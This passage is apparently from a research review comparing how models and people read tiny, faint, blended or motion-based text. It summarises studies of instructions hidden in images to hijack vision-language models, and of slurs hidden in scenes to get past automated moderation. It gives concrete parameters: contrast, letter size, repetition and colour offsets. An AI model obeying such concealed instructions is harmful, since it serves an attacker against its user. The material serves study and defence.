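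Models differ in how reliably their stated confidence indicates whether shrinking has erased a detail. Among questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph, the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer to the whole photograph in 43% and 48% of cases, compared with 5% and 9% for the two Claude models.

### Clean print and blurred scenes

Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, found almost the same limit for clean print with a different test. They generated 50 pages of Snellen charts, the rows of shrinking letters that opticians use, and asked models to transcribe them. Most models transcribed at least 90% of the characters correctly down to a text height of about 5 pixels.

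The pass marks of the two experiments are more similar than they look. If errors are independent, a model must get about 87% of characters right to read half of all five-character codes perfectly (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). The 5 pixels found here therefore agrees with the 4 to 6 found on the smallest canvas, so the figure is fairly reliable for black text on white.

Older models needed slightly larger letters. GPT-4o (2024) fell below the 90% mark at 7.2 pixels, o3 at 6.6, GPT-5 at 6.3 and GPT-4.1 at 6.0. At 4 pixels, even current models got most characters wrong. GPT-6 Astra got 27% right and Kimi K2.6 got 40%. The limit has fallen by only a couple of pixels in two years, and it can't fall much further because a letter needs a few pixels to have a recognisable shape.

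Text in photographs of real objects was much harder for models to read than clean print. Tang and Shin recruited 244 people, most of whom filmed packaging, books and other printed objects while walking backwards. The median height of the text shrank from 28.0 pixels to 10.9 as they moved away. Tang and Shin used the close-up at the start to determine the correct answer for the later frames. Models began to lose accuracy at about 20 pixels, four times the limit for clean print.

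The gap is plausible because movement, poor focus and video compression remove fine detail, so a blurred 20-pixel letter may have no more usable shape than a sharp one a fraction of its size. But the factor of four isn't exact, because the charts were scored on single characters and the video test on whole words in any order. Tang and Shin also estimated text height in later frames from the size of the object, since the words had become too blurred to measure.

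When an attacker types words directly into an image file, the letters are clean, so the relevant threshold is 5 pixels. For a sticker or label photographed from across a room, 20 pixels is more realistic.

Training also affects the limit. Tang and Shin trained two Qwen3-VL models further on frames from their videos. On text of 20 pixels or less, word-level scores on a 0-to-100 scale rose by 14.2 points for the smaller model and 9.9 for the larger. The original models tended to focus on the largest print and skip the fine print, while the retrained ones focused more on the small text. A model may therefore overlook a tiny instruction beside a large headline even when the instruction is large enough for it to read.

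Both experiments asked the model to read the text, and Vohra and Xu also circled it in red, so they measured whether a model can read the text rather than how likely it is to notice it. But a hidden instruction consists of ordinary words, which are easier to complete from context than random codes. Pointing out the text makes a model more likely to read it than in a real attack, and using codes makes it less likely, but neither experiment measured by how much.

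### How faint text can be

The most relevant test of contrast comes from *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (March 2025). Cheng, Xiao and colleagues hid a one-sentence instruction in images by making the letters 25% opaque, near-black (RGB 5) on black, or near-white (RGB 250) on white. They then asked models to output only the instruction in the image, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the instruction exactly.

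Most models kept high success rates, especially with the near-black and near-white letters. The full study covered LLaVA-v1.6, InternVL 2.5, Ovis 2 and Qwen2.5-VL, in sizes from 7 to 78 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cheng and colleagues plotted the success rates without giving the numbers, so we can conclude that most models could read the text, but not exactly how often. Several of the smaller models read the instruction but did not obey it.

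The models did better with near-white letters (RGB 250) than with letters at 25% opacity, even though the translucent letters can have far more contrast. Black letters at 25% opacity on a white area come out at about RGB 191, with a Weber contrast of 48%, compared with 4.4% for RGB 250 on white. A likely reason is that the near-white letters stood on a uniform colour, while a photograph shows through translucent letters and breaks up their outlines.

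Zhu's faint text on pet photographs supports the same conclusion, since it misled LLaVA-Next-72B while changing pixel values by at most 8 out of 255. The attack's success rate probably understates how often the model could read the text, because the model may have read it without being misled.

Neither experiment found a threshold. Cheng and colleagues tried one contrast for each kind of concealment, and finding a threshold would require testing many contrasts at several letter sizes. They also described the text as nearly imperceptible to humans without testing whether people could read it, although people can often read large letters in RGB 250 on white.

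Thresholds do exist for a simpler task. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted the standard measurement of human contrast sensitivity for eight open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They generated square patches of visual noise, each filtered to contain only coarse, medium or fine detail, at 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8. For each patch they asked the model whether the image contained a pattern, using 25 different wordings of the question. They fitted the share of "yes" answers with the curve

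P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

where c is the contrast and α and β set the curve's position and steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P reaches 50%.

No model matched the human reference curve in both shape and overall level. Correlation with the human curve's shape ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The models fell short mostly on coarse detail. Some models were more sensitive than people to fine detail, where human sensitivity drops.

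That last result depends on an assumption about viewing distance, so it may not explain why models read tiny, faint print. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues converted pixels to visual angle at 64 pixels per degree. At that scale, the finest patterns, at 32 cycles per degree, have stripes one pixel wide. A person who moved closer or enlarged the patch would see those stripes more easily, but the model's input would stay the same.

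The thresholds also depend on how readily a model says yes, because the fitted curve assumes that a model never reports a pattern at zero contrast. A model that tends to agree with questions would appear more sensitive than it is. The wording of the question mattered a good deal for some models, especially the InternVL 2.5 family. A model trained on millions of images of text may also recognise a faint letter more easily than faint noise. The study casts doubt on any claim that models generally see contrast better than people, but we can't use it to predict which letters they will read.

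### What happens to a difference of five units

How well a person can see RGB 250 text on a white background depends on the screen, the room's lighting and the person's eyesight, but a model receives the colour values directly. If someone typed the text into a digital image and saved it losslessly, every background pixel is exactly 255 and every pixel fully covered by a letter is exactly 250, with no glare or random noise from a sensor or retina to hide the difference.

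Before the encoder processes the pixels, the software usually normalises them, which means shifting and scaling the values to a convenient range:

x = (v / 255 − m) / s

Here v is the colour value, and m and s are fixed numbers. Qwen3-VL uses 0.5 for both, so black becomes −1, white becomes 1 and RGB 250 becomes 0.961. The difference of 5 units between white and RGB 250 is now 0.039, which is still 2% of the range from black to white because normalisation applies the same shift and scale to every pixel. Storing the values in a 16-bit format doesn't erase the difference either, because even in bfloat16, one of the coarser formats, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are only about 0.004 apart.

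Near-black letters are just as readable to the model, since the step from 0 to 5 also becomes 0.039. On a screen, though, going from 255 to 250 changes the light by about 29 times as much as going from 0 to 5, by the W3C formula. Stray light can therefore wash out the dark letters for a person, but it does not reach the model.

The difference in pixel values still has to affect the model's answer. The encoder's first step multiplies the pixel values in each patch by learned weights and adds them up, so a letter 5 units lighter or darker than its background changes the result 2% as much as a black letter on white would. Later layers have to separate that small change from everything else in the picture. On a blank square nothing else varies, which may be why Goodside's trick worked. In a picture of gravel or foliage, the background causes much larger changes than the letter does.

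Shrinking an image makes faint text fainter as well as smaller, because each new pixel is roughly an average of the old pixels it replaces. If a stroke is w pixels wide and the image shrinks by a factor k larger than w, the stroke keeps at most about w/k of its difference from the background. Claude receives an 8000 by 6000 image shrunk by a factor of about 3.6. A stroke 2 pixels wide in RGB 250 then differs from a white background by 5 × 2 / 3.6 = 2.8 units, which rounds to 3. A one-pixel stroke differs by 1.4 units, which rounds to 1. At a factor just above 10, the one-pixel stroke would differ by less than half a unit and round to zero, while a black stroke of the same width would still differ by about 25 units.

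JPEG compression can erase faint letters without changing their size. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are larger for fine patterns. In JPEG's standard example table for brightness, which many programs use at quality 50, the step for the finest vertical stripes is 61. One-pixel stripes that alternate between brightness values of 255 and 250 have a strength of only about 18 in that pattern. This rounds to zero, and the block comes out blank. Black and white stripes have a strength of over 900, so they remain. At quality 95 the steps are a tenth as large, so the faint stripes remain too.

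Anthropic warns developers that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read, and that compressing an image repeatedly makes this worse. Neither Vohra and Xu nor Cheng and colleagues measured how reading limits change with compression quality. A faint instruction that works in a lossless PNG file may fail after a messaging service recompresses the picture.

### People and models on one scale

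In the earlier example of an 8,000 by 6,000 image with capitals 12 pixels tall, Claude receives the capitals at about 3.3 pixels tall, and Sonnet 5.5 reads a code at that size half the time. If a person opens the same image in a window 1,600 pixels wide, on a 96-dpi monitor 60 cm away, the capitals are 2.4 pixels, or 0.64 mm, tall. They span about 3.6 arcminutes, below the 5 arcminutes that normal eyesight requires.

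| How the image appears on the monitor | Height of the capitals | Visual angle at 60 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 1,600 pixels wide | 2.4 pixels | 3.6 arcminutes |
| The copy Claude receives, 2,212 pixels wide | 3.3 pixels | 5.0 arcminutes |
| Original at full size, 8,000 pixels wide | 12 pixels | 18.2 arcminutes |

The model seems more likely to read the code than the person, since it has an even chance and the person almost certainly can't read it. Moving closer wouldn't help the person much, because the window has already discarded the detail. At 30 cm the capitals would span 7.3 arcminutes, but the screen would still draw them with 2.4 pixels, and people need a grid of about 4 by 4 samples to recognise tiny letters.

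The person can recover the detail by viewing the image at full size. The capitals then span 18 arcminutes, large enough to read comfortably, while Claude still gets only 3.3 pixels per letter unless somebody sends it a crop. But the person sees only a 1,600-pixel-wide part of the picture, about a twenty-fifth of its area, and has to scroll through the rest, which a reviewer who doesn't suspect anything has little reason to do.

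A person viewing the copy of the image that Claude receives would be on nearly equal terms with it. At 60 cm the capitals would span 5.0 arcminutes, which is the limit of normal eyesight, and have slightly fewer pixels than people usually need. Sonnet's limit of 3.3 to 4.4 received pixels is close to the human minimum of about four samples. The two limits come from different letters and pass marks, so a small difference between them would be meaningless.

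People miss small black print that a model can read mainly because of how they view images. A program that fits a picture to a window may shrink it more than the AI service does, and the person may sit too far away or look elsewhere. The model processes every part of its copy at the same resolution, whereas human vision blurs towards the edges. The print is even harder for people to read on a phone, where the whole picture may be only a few centimetres wide, though somebody who zoomed in would be able to read smaller print than the model can.

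The answer is less clear for faint text. Models have an advantage with near-black letters on black, because screens and room lighting can hide these from people entirely. With near-white letters on white, people who look carefully may do just as well. Small open models also have low sensitivity to coarse patterns, which gives no reason to assume that models detect contrast better than people.

None of these studies compared how well people and models read the same faint text. To compare them, a researcher would have to test both on the same files, at several sizes and contrasts, with the same pass mark. People would need to see each file both fitted to a window and at full size, to separate the effects of eyesight and display.

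## What text can people read that models cannot?

People can read large, soft letters beneath sharper detail with little trouble, but models often miss them. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 images. Ten people read the soft letters in 96.3% of them, while none of six models got above 1%. People also do much better than models with characters cut into pieces, words printed on top of each other and letters that appear only through movement.

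These letters are not too small for the models. Most are large, and shrinking the image, which erases tiny print, often makes them readable.

Text that people can read but a model can't is a risk to services that use models to check images for banned content, because someone can post a banned message that the model approves and other people read. Such text can't give the model instructions.

### Sharp and soft detail in one picture

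Every image mixes fine and coarse detail. Blurring an image removes the fine detail, or high spatial frequencies, and keeps the coarse. Subtracting the blurred copy from the original does the opposite and leaves only edges and thin lines. In 2006 Aude Oliva, Antonio Torralba and Philippe Schyns described hybrid images, which combine the coarse part of one picture with the fine part of another:

H = blur₁(A) + (B − blur₂(B))

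H combines the soft shading of A with the sharp edges of B, so it contains both pictures in the same place. The two blurs can differ in strength.

A viewer mostly sees B up close and A from across the room. On a 96-dpi monitor 60 cm away, one degree of vision covers about 40 pixels, so thin lines that repeat every 4 pixels have 10 cycles per degree, and soft shading that repeats every 40 pixels has 1. From 1.8 metres away, these figures rise to 30 and 3. Someone with 20/20 vision can barely resolve 30 cycles per degree, so the lines fade, but the shading stays visible because 3 cycles per degree is close to the range where the eye is most sensitive.

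Squinting can have a similar effect. If both layers are clear enough, a person can also read one and then the other without moving, by paying attention to the lines or to the shading. A model can't step back from an image, though other software can shrink or blur the image before the model processes it.

Decoy Font, which Eric Lu released on the website Mixfont in July 2026, draws two letters at each position, one as a thin, sharp outline and the other as soft shading. In one example, the outlines that models are meant to read spell "SORRY ROBOT", while the shading meant for people spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

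### DecoyBench

İncidelen and colleagues used Decoy Font to build DecoyBench, a set of 300 images that each combine two English phrases of equal length, averaging 17 characters. Every image comes in two sizes, 512 by 512 and 64 by 64 pixels.

The ten human readers worked in pairs, and each pair read a fifth of the images at both sizes. They had no time limit and could sit at any distance. The models received two prompts. The plain prompt was a request for all the text in the image. The guided prompt included an explanation that there were two layers and an instruction to ignore the outlines, as if the image were blurred. An answer counted as correct only if the whole phrase matched, ignoring capitals and extra spaces.

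The table gives the share of images read correctly, with the plain prompt for the models.

| Reader | Sharp letters, 512 pixels | Soft letters, 512 pixels | Sharp letters, 64 pixels | Soft letters, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 93.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
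| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.3% | 0% | 0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.7% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

The guided prompt hardly helped. The best result on the soft letters at 512 pixels was 1.0%, or three images, from GPT-5.6 Luna.

With the guided prompt, the two Gemini models went up to almost two phrases per image, while the Claude models still returned one. Most of the extra phrases had nothing to do with the shading. A few contained some correct letters, with plausible guesses for the rest, so the models must have picked up a little of the soft layer. An invented phrase can do more harm than a missing one, because a user may take it for a real reading.

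Shrinking an image from 512 to 64 pixels averages away the thin outlines, for people as well as models, but keeps the shading. Shrinking adds no information, so the models' success at 64 pixels shows that the larger image already contained what they needed and that they could recognise the letter shapes. When an image contains both sharp and soft letters, these models favour the sharp ones.

DecoyBench doesn't establish exactly why. İncidelen and colleagues never showed models the soft letters alone at 512 pixels, so we don't know whether the outlines mask them or whether models have trouble reading big, blurry letters even on a clean background. They also tested only two sizes, one font style and one language.

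The human score at 512 pixels may be slightly too high. Each reader saw both sizes of the same images, and anyone who saw the small version first would already have known the soft phrase. Readers also knew from the instructions that there might be more than one text. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 95 percentage points.

### Words hidden in generated scenes

Image generators can hide a word in a scene by arranging buildings, trees and shadows so that their light and dark areas form letters. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) built HC-Bench, a test set of 112 scenes with hidden content. Half of them hide text, in Latin or other scripts such as Chinese, and half hide objects.

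The SemVink paper tested 11 models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on images with hidden words or objects. When asked what was hidden, most models found nothing, and the best scored 5.4%. Asking whether the particular word or object was in the image gave away the answer, but raised the best score only to 10.7%. When the images were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels, which is the SemVink method, every model scored between 91% and 100%.

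Later tests found much smaller gains. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the 56 HC-Bench images that hide text. They also built SquintBench, a set of 1,076 images from a working content-moderation system. Most are profile photos with web addresses, contact details or slogans hidden in their coarse structure.

The HC-Bench columns below are percentages. The SquintBench columns are scores from 0 to 100 for how closely a model's transcription matches the correct one. The correct transcription includes any ordinary visible text. "One-eighth" means each side of the image was an eighth of its original length.

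| Model | HC-Bench, original | HC-Bench, one-eighth | SquintBench, original | SquintBench, one-eighth | SquintBench, 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 33.9 | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.8 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.8 | 28.6 | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8 | 26.8 | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

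Newer and larger models are no better at reading the original images than the 2025 models were. Shrinking the images helps all five models on HC-Bench, but none gets near 91%.

In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) found a case where shrinking the images hurt performance. The score of Qwen2-VL-2B, a very small model, fell from 17.0% to 2.7% on the full HC-Bench. They suggest that the shrunken images contained too little information for the model's encoder.

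Part of the disagreement may come from how Li and colleagues asked their questions. If a model failed the direct question, they could ask a follow-up that contained the answer, and saying yes is much easier than reading a word.

The strength of the hidden pattern also matters. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 scenes at three strengths and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them. At full size, the model read 0.1% of the weakest hidden words, 0.7% of the middle group and 6.9% of the strongest. When the images were shrunk to 40 pixels, it read 9.1%, 68.8% and 82.9%. The patterns in HC-Bench fall between the weakest and middle strengths. The comparison is rough because the generators and models differ, but it suggests that we should expect scores well below 91%.

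HC-Bench is also weak evidence that people read better than models. Li and colleagues describe finding hidden content as instinctive for people but report no human test. Peng and colleagues gave HC-Bench's 56 text images to two readers and allowed them to squint. On average, the readers recovered the hidden text in only 35.7% of the images.

SquintBench is better evidence, because six people scored 98.6 on it and no model in the table scored above 26.5 on the original images. However, it is not a fair sample of all hidden text, because its images had all caused trouble for a moderation model, and text that nobody noticed could not have been included. The scores show that the gap exists in real images, but not how often models miss hidden text in general.

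It is unclear why shrinking the images did not improve the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on SquintBench. Smaller Claude and GPT models read DecoyBench almost perfectly at 64 pixels, so small images are not a problem in themselves. Shrinking may not help because it also erases the ordinary text that counts towards the score. Language may also matter, since nearly all the images mix Chinese and Latin characters, and Claude Opus 5 scored 14.3 for the Chinese and 33.5 for the Latin on the original images.

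### Why shrinking can restore reading

Li and colleagues argue that repeated background detail obscures the hidden pattern. They found that a large image produced about 1,000 nearly identical tokens, while a shrunken one produced about 10. But a smaller image has fewer tokens of every kind, so these counts alone can't show that repetition is why models miss the pattern.

Peng and colleagues separated some of the possible causes in experiments with Qwen3.5-9B on SquintBench. Blurring the images without changing their size or number of tokens raised the score from 26.4 to 39.3. Cutting each image to 64 tokens gave a score of only 29.2, but adding a stronger blur at the same 64 tokens gave 67.0. Increasing the contrast didn't help.

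Fine detail therefore seems to be the main obstacle. Having fewer tokens may also help, but we can't tell how much, because the step that reduced their number also removed some detail.

The output of the model's vision encoder does indicate whether an image contains hidden text. Peng and colleagues generated 500 pairs of similar scenes, one with hidden text and one without, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart from the encoder's output. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that had to identify the hidden character did much worse, scoring at most 0.72 for ten Chinese characters and 0.61 for ten Latin letters. They improved when they used only the parts of the image that contained the character, so some of the difficulty is in finding those parts.

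More training can remove much of the weakness. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to match the predictions of a copy of itself that also received a shrunken image and the correct transcription. The trained model scored 88.6 on the original full-size images. Training only the vision encoder gave 71.1, while training only the language part gave 29.3, barely above the starting point, so most of the problem lies in the encoder, at least in this model. The training slightly lowered the model's score on a test of reading documents, from 95.9 to 93.0.

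Models also fill in hidden words by guessing. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with anagrams, accuracy on shrunken images fell by 34.8 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from the new letter order, which changes the shape of the pattern. Still, a test that hides only dictionary words probably overestimates how well shrinking an image would reveal web addresses and usernames, which are often not real words.

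### Cut characters and overlaid words

Models can also fail to read text that has no soft shading. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made large, sharp, high-contrast text for *Visible Yet Unreadable*, and models could rarely read it.

The Chinese half of the test used 100 four-character idioms, with the characters cut horizontally, vertically or diagonally and pieces of different characters joined together. The English half used 100 eight-letter words, with the first four letters printed in red and the last four in green in the same place. For example, "hardware" became a red "hard" and a green "ware" on top of each other.

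Ten people, each reading their native language, got every item right. The best model on the idioms, Claude Opus 4.1, got 5.2% exactly right with a prompt explaining how the characters were made. GPT-5 got 5.0% with a different prompt. On the English words, GPT-5 had the best result, about 20%.

The Chinese results look only slightly better with partial credit. Qwen2-VL-7B scored highest for similarity to the correct idiom, at 24.4%, but never got a whole idiom right. Telling the models that the image showed an idiom often lowered this score, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 15.5% to 1.8%. The hint probably encouraged the models to name a familiar idiom instead of working out the pieces.

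Some English words were much easier for the models than others. They read "keyboard" correctly in 55.6% of attempts but never "hardware" or "checksum". Zhang and colleagues link the failures to letters whose strokes overlap heavily. People didn't find those words noticeably harder, presumably because they can use the colours to separate the two halves.

A perfect human score is a little suspicious because it doesn't show how close the readers came to making mistakes. The more detailed English prompt was also misleading, since it described the two halves as "diagonally fused". The models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on their successors, so the result may be out of date. A model that can run code could also get around the English version with a short program that separates red from green, because image files store the two colors separately.

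### Letters that exist only in motion

In the most extreme case, the text is visible only while the dots that form it are moving. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos made of random black and white dots. In the 210 videos that contain words, the dots inside the letters move one way and the dots around them move the other way. People see the letters because the eye groups dots that move together. If they pause the video, the letters disappear.

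Six people identified the words in 98.9% of the videos. All 29 models scored zero, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. (Another passage in the paper mentions 85.7% accuracy on words above a certain signal strength, which is hard to reconcile with those zeros.)

Software often gives a model only a sample of a video's frames. Missing frames can explain the models' failure at one frame per second, where people couldn't read anything either, but not at higher rates. People scored 59.4% at 10 frames per second and 95.0% at 20, while the four models tested at different rates stayed at zero even at 30. Training two models on 400 of the videos didn't help them either.

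Models can read many of the words once ordinary software turns the movement into lines. Upadhyay and colleagues used optical flow, a long-established method for estimating how each part of a picture moves between frames, and drew the boundaries between the moving areas onto the video. GPT-4o then read 56.2% of the words and Qwen2-VL-7B read 51.0%.

*Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) proposes using a moving image with a hidden number to keep bots out of online surveys. It found the same weakness in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Thinking. Gemini answered with a made-up number in all ten attempts. GPT-5-Thinking spent minutes writing programs to extract the number, but stopped without an answer each time. Newer models may be better at writing such programs, but there are no published results for them on either test.

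### What automated moderation lets through

Hidden text is a practical problem for platforms that rely on software to decide what people may post. To measure this in *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined 62 slurs and hate symbols with 30 harmless scenes, producing 1,860 images.

Three members of the research team then looked for the messages. They noticed them immediately in 1,031 images, and in another 540 only after blurring or shrinking the image. Symbols were much easier to notice than words. Of the 604 images with a visible slur, they spotted 248 at first glance. They knew which messages to look for, so an ordinary user would probably notice fewer.

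GPT-4o recognised every message as hateful when it appeared on its own. When the messages were hidden in scenes, it recognised 2.3% of the slurs and 3.2% of the symbols. It recognised only 5.3% of the hidden slurs that the annotators had noticed immediately. LLaVA-Next did best of the nine vision-language models, recognising 10.2% of the slurs and 9.0% of the symbols when a prompt led it through the search step by step.

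The models mostly failed to read the messages, rather than reading them and judging them acceptable. Qu and colleagues made 260 similar scenes, each with a hidden digit, and asked models what was in them. No model identified more than 9.5% of the digits.

Specialised moderation software did little better. Q16, an open-source classifier and the best of six programs tested, flagged 69.6% of the slurs shown plainly but only 20.9% of the hidden ones. The test included no harmless images to measure how often Q16 flags scenery alone, so some of those detections may have been luck. The commercial services from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft flagged between 0% and 1% of the hidden slurs, but they also missed most of the plain ones, so hiding the slurs was not the main reason they failed.

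All these models and services date from 2025 or earlier, but the low SquintBench scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that the gap remains. The SquintBench images come from real moderation work, and the people who posted them were advertising things the platform had banned.

Models can detect many more of these messages if the image is processed first. When Qu and colleagues blurred each image and then evened out its contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%. Those rates don't account for false alarms, which can be a serious drawback. In tests by Chen and Soydaner, simple filters like these reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hateful images caught and the share of harmless ones cleared) of only about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

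Chen and Soydaner got much better results with a system that compares seven processed versions of each image with a library of known hateful messages. It reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%, and most of the messages it missed were faint symbols. The system is much less useful against new messages because it can only identify messages already in its library.

A moderation service can't simply replace every image with a smaller copy, because shrinking reveals soft letters but erases small print. When Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B both the original and a one-eighth-size copy, its SquintBench score rose from 26.5 to 59.0, but its score on a separate test of questions about diagrams fell from 86.7 to 52.4.

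## How much does hiding an instruction reduce its effect on the model?

Text that is small or faint enough for people to overlook is usually harder for a model to read too, so hiding an instruction tends to lower its success rate. The size of the drop depends on the model. In *Repeat-After-Me* (September 2026), success against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fell from 47% to 0% as the injected text approached the colour of the page, while success against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 85% to 77%.

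Several other experiments varied the size or contrast of the text and measured how much this changed the instruction's effect on the model. None of them tested whether people could see the text.

### Faint text on photographs of pets

Zhu (October 2025) varied contrast and letter size in the experiment on LLaVA-Next-72B, where hidden text told the model to pick the wrong breed of cat or dog. Zhu resized all 500 photographs to 672 by 672 pixels. A program then found the part of each photograph where the colour varied least, and wrote the text there by changing every colour value inside the letters by 8, 16 or 32 units out of 255.

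The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the model chose the attacker's breed when the text appeared once.

| Font size | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 48.6 | 65.6 |
| 30 | 26.6 | 48.6 | 68.0 |
| 40 | 24.6 | 46.4 | 69.4 |
| 50 | 17.4 | 37.6 | 64.8 |

The model would sometimes have picked the attacker's breed even without the hidden text. It ordinarily misidentified 9% of the photographs, and if those mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong breeds, it would pick the attacker's breed 3% of the time. On that assumption, the faintest text at size 10 had almost no effect.

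At the middle font sizes, raising the contrast from 8 to 32 units increased the success rate from about 25% to nearly 70%. It made little difference for the smallest letters. The newest models can read clean black capitals in a 10-pixel font, which are about 7 pixels tall, but LLaVA-Next-72B dates from 2024 and the letters in this test were on photographs.

Faint letters did worse at the largest size than at the middle sizes. A long line of big type needs a large area of even colour, and many photographs don't have one. At 32 units, an uneven background mattered less because the letters still stood out against it.

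Repeating the text raised the best results to 37.6% at a contrast of 8 units (with eight copies), 65.4% at 16 (with four) and 76.6% at 32 (with four). Eight copies were no better than four at the higher contrasts, and Zhu suggests that too many copies interfere with each other. Each copy also gives a person another chance to notice the text.

Zhu picked these results as the best of 15 combinations of size and repetition, which inflates them, but probably only slightly, because neighbouring combinations scored almost the same. Zhu also didn't report a success rate for plainly visible text on the same photographs, which is a more serious limitation. We know that success halved between 32 units and 8, but not how far it had already fallen at 32 from the rate for visible text.

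### What the pixel cap measures

The limits of 8, 16 and 32 units come from research on adversarial noise. They cap the largest change to any single colour value:

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, i runs over every red, green and blue value, and ε is the cap. The cap is easy to calculate and lets researchers compare different attacks on equal terms, as Zhu did with faint text and noise. But it ignores how many pixels change, where they are and whether they form a shape.

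The same change in RGB value also produces different contrasts on different backgrounds. By the W3C formula, darkening white by 8 units gives a Weber contrast of 7%, while darkening middle grey (RGB 128) by the same amount gives 13%. On black, a change of 8 units may be invisible in a bright room.

Text 32 RGB units darker than a white background has a Weber contrast of 26%. That is higher than the contrast of RGB 233 text on white, which people in experiments by Legge and colleagues could read at about two-thirds of their normal speed when the letters were large. The 76.6% success rate is weak evidence about hidden text because many viewers could read text with 26% contrast if they looked at it.

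People may still be able to read the text at 8 units. Capitals in a 30-pixel font are about 21 pixels tall, or 32 arcminutes on a 96-dpi monitor at 60 cm. By the rough rule that Legge and colleagues fitted for single letters, someone with good eyesight needs letters 8 units darker than white to be about 17 arcminutes tall. A person who looked at the right part of a plain white background could therefore probably read these capitals. They would be harder to see against fur, grass or a patterned sofa.

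*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) confirms that changes within the same cap are not equally visible. In the study, 42 people who had passed attention checks pressed an arrow key to alter a photograph gradually, and stopped when they first noticed a difference. On a picture of a cat, the median person noticed a change to a block of 8 by 12 pixels at 35 units, but a change to a block of 101 by 101 pixels at only 12. A cap of 16 would therefore allow changes to the large block that most of them noticed, while forbidding stronger changes to the small block that most of them missed.

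Position mattered too. The median threshold was 62 units when the change affected 288 red values scattered at random over the cat picture, and 37 when the same number of values lay around the cat's eyes. On a picture of a panda, people noticed a change to a large block at 6 units but a change to the whole image only at 9.5, perhaps because the block had a visible edge.

These thresholds don't transfer directly to letters. Letters have many edges, which should make them easier to notice, but their strokes are thin and cover few pixels. The subjects in Sen and colleagues' study also knew a change was coming and could flip back to the original. A real viewer has no original to compare against and would probably miss larger changes.

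A cap on how much pixel values may change can also rule out changes that people barely notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of rotating or shifting an image slightly, which changes many pixel values a great deal.

Whole-image similarity scores are no better for this purpose. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) includes results for ATPI, an earlier method that inserts an instruction as text and adjusts its colour, size and position to make it more readable to the model. The altered images scored 98 to 99% on structural similarity, a common measure of how alike two pictures are. A line of text covers only a small part of the image, so the score would be high even if anyone could read the line.

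### Letters that blend into a photograph

Ways of hiding text can differ greatly in success rate even when they change brightness by the same amount. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on GPT-4-turbo, a predecessor of GPT-4o, by adding instructions to photographs of everyday scenes. An attack counted as successful when the model gave the attacker's phrase instead of describing the picture.

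The researchers started with bright purple text, without trying to hide it. In that colour, the wording they used for most later tests worked every time. They then made the text close in colour to the background by using a small brightness offset (the number of units added to or subtracted from the background colour).

| Colour of the letters | Brightness offset | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the patch behind each letter | +5 | 0% |
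| Average of the patch behind each letter | +10 | 15% |
| Average of the patch behind each letter | +20 | 19% |
| Each pixel blended with the one behind it | small | 10% at most |
| One colour for the whole text | +20 | 41% |
| One colour, with longer wording | 0 | 18% |
| One colour, with longer wording | +15 | 52% |
| One colour, with longer wording | +20 | 64% |

The text that blended in most was the least successful. Splitting the text over several regions raised the best success rate for patch-coloured letters to only 25%. Darkening the letters worked less well than brightening them, succeeding 11% of the time at −20.

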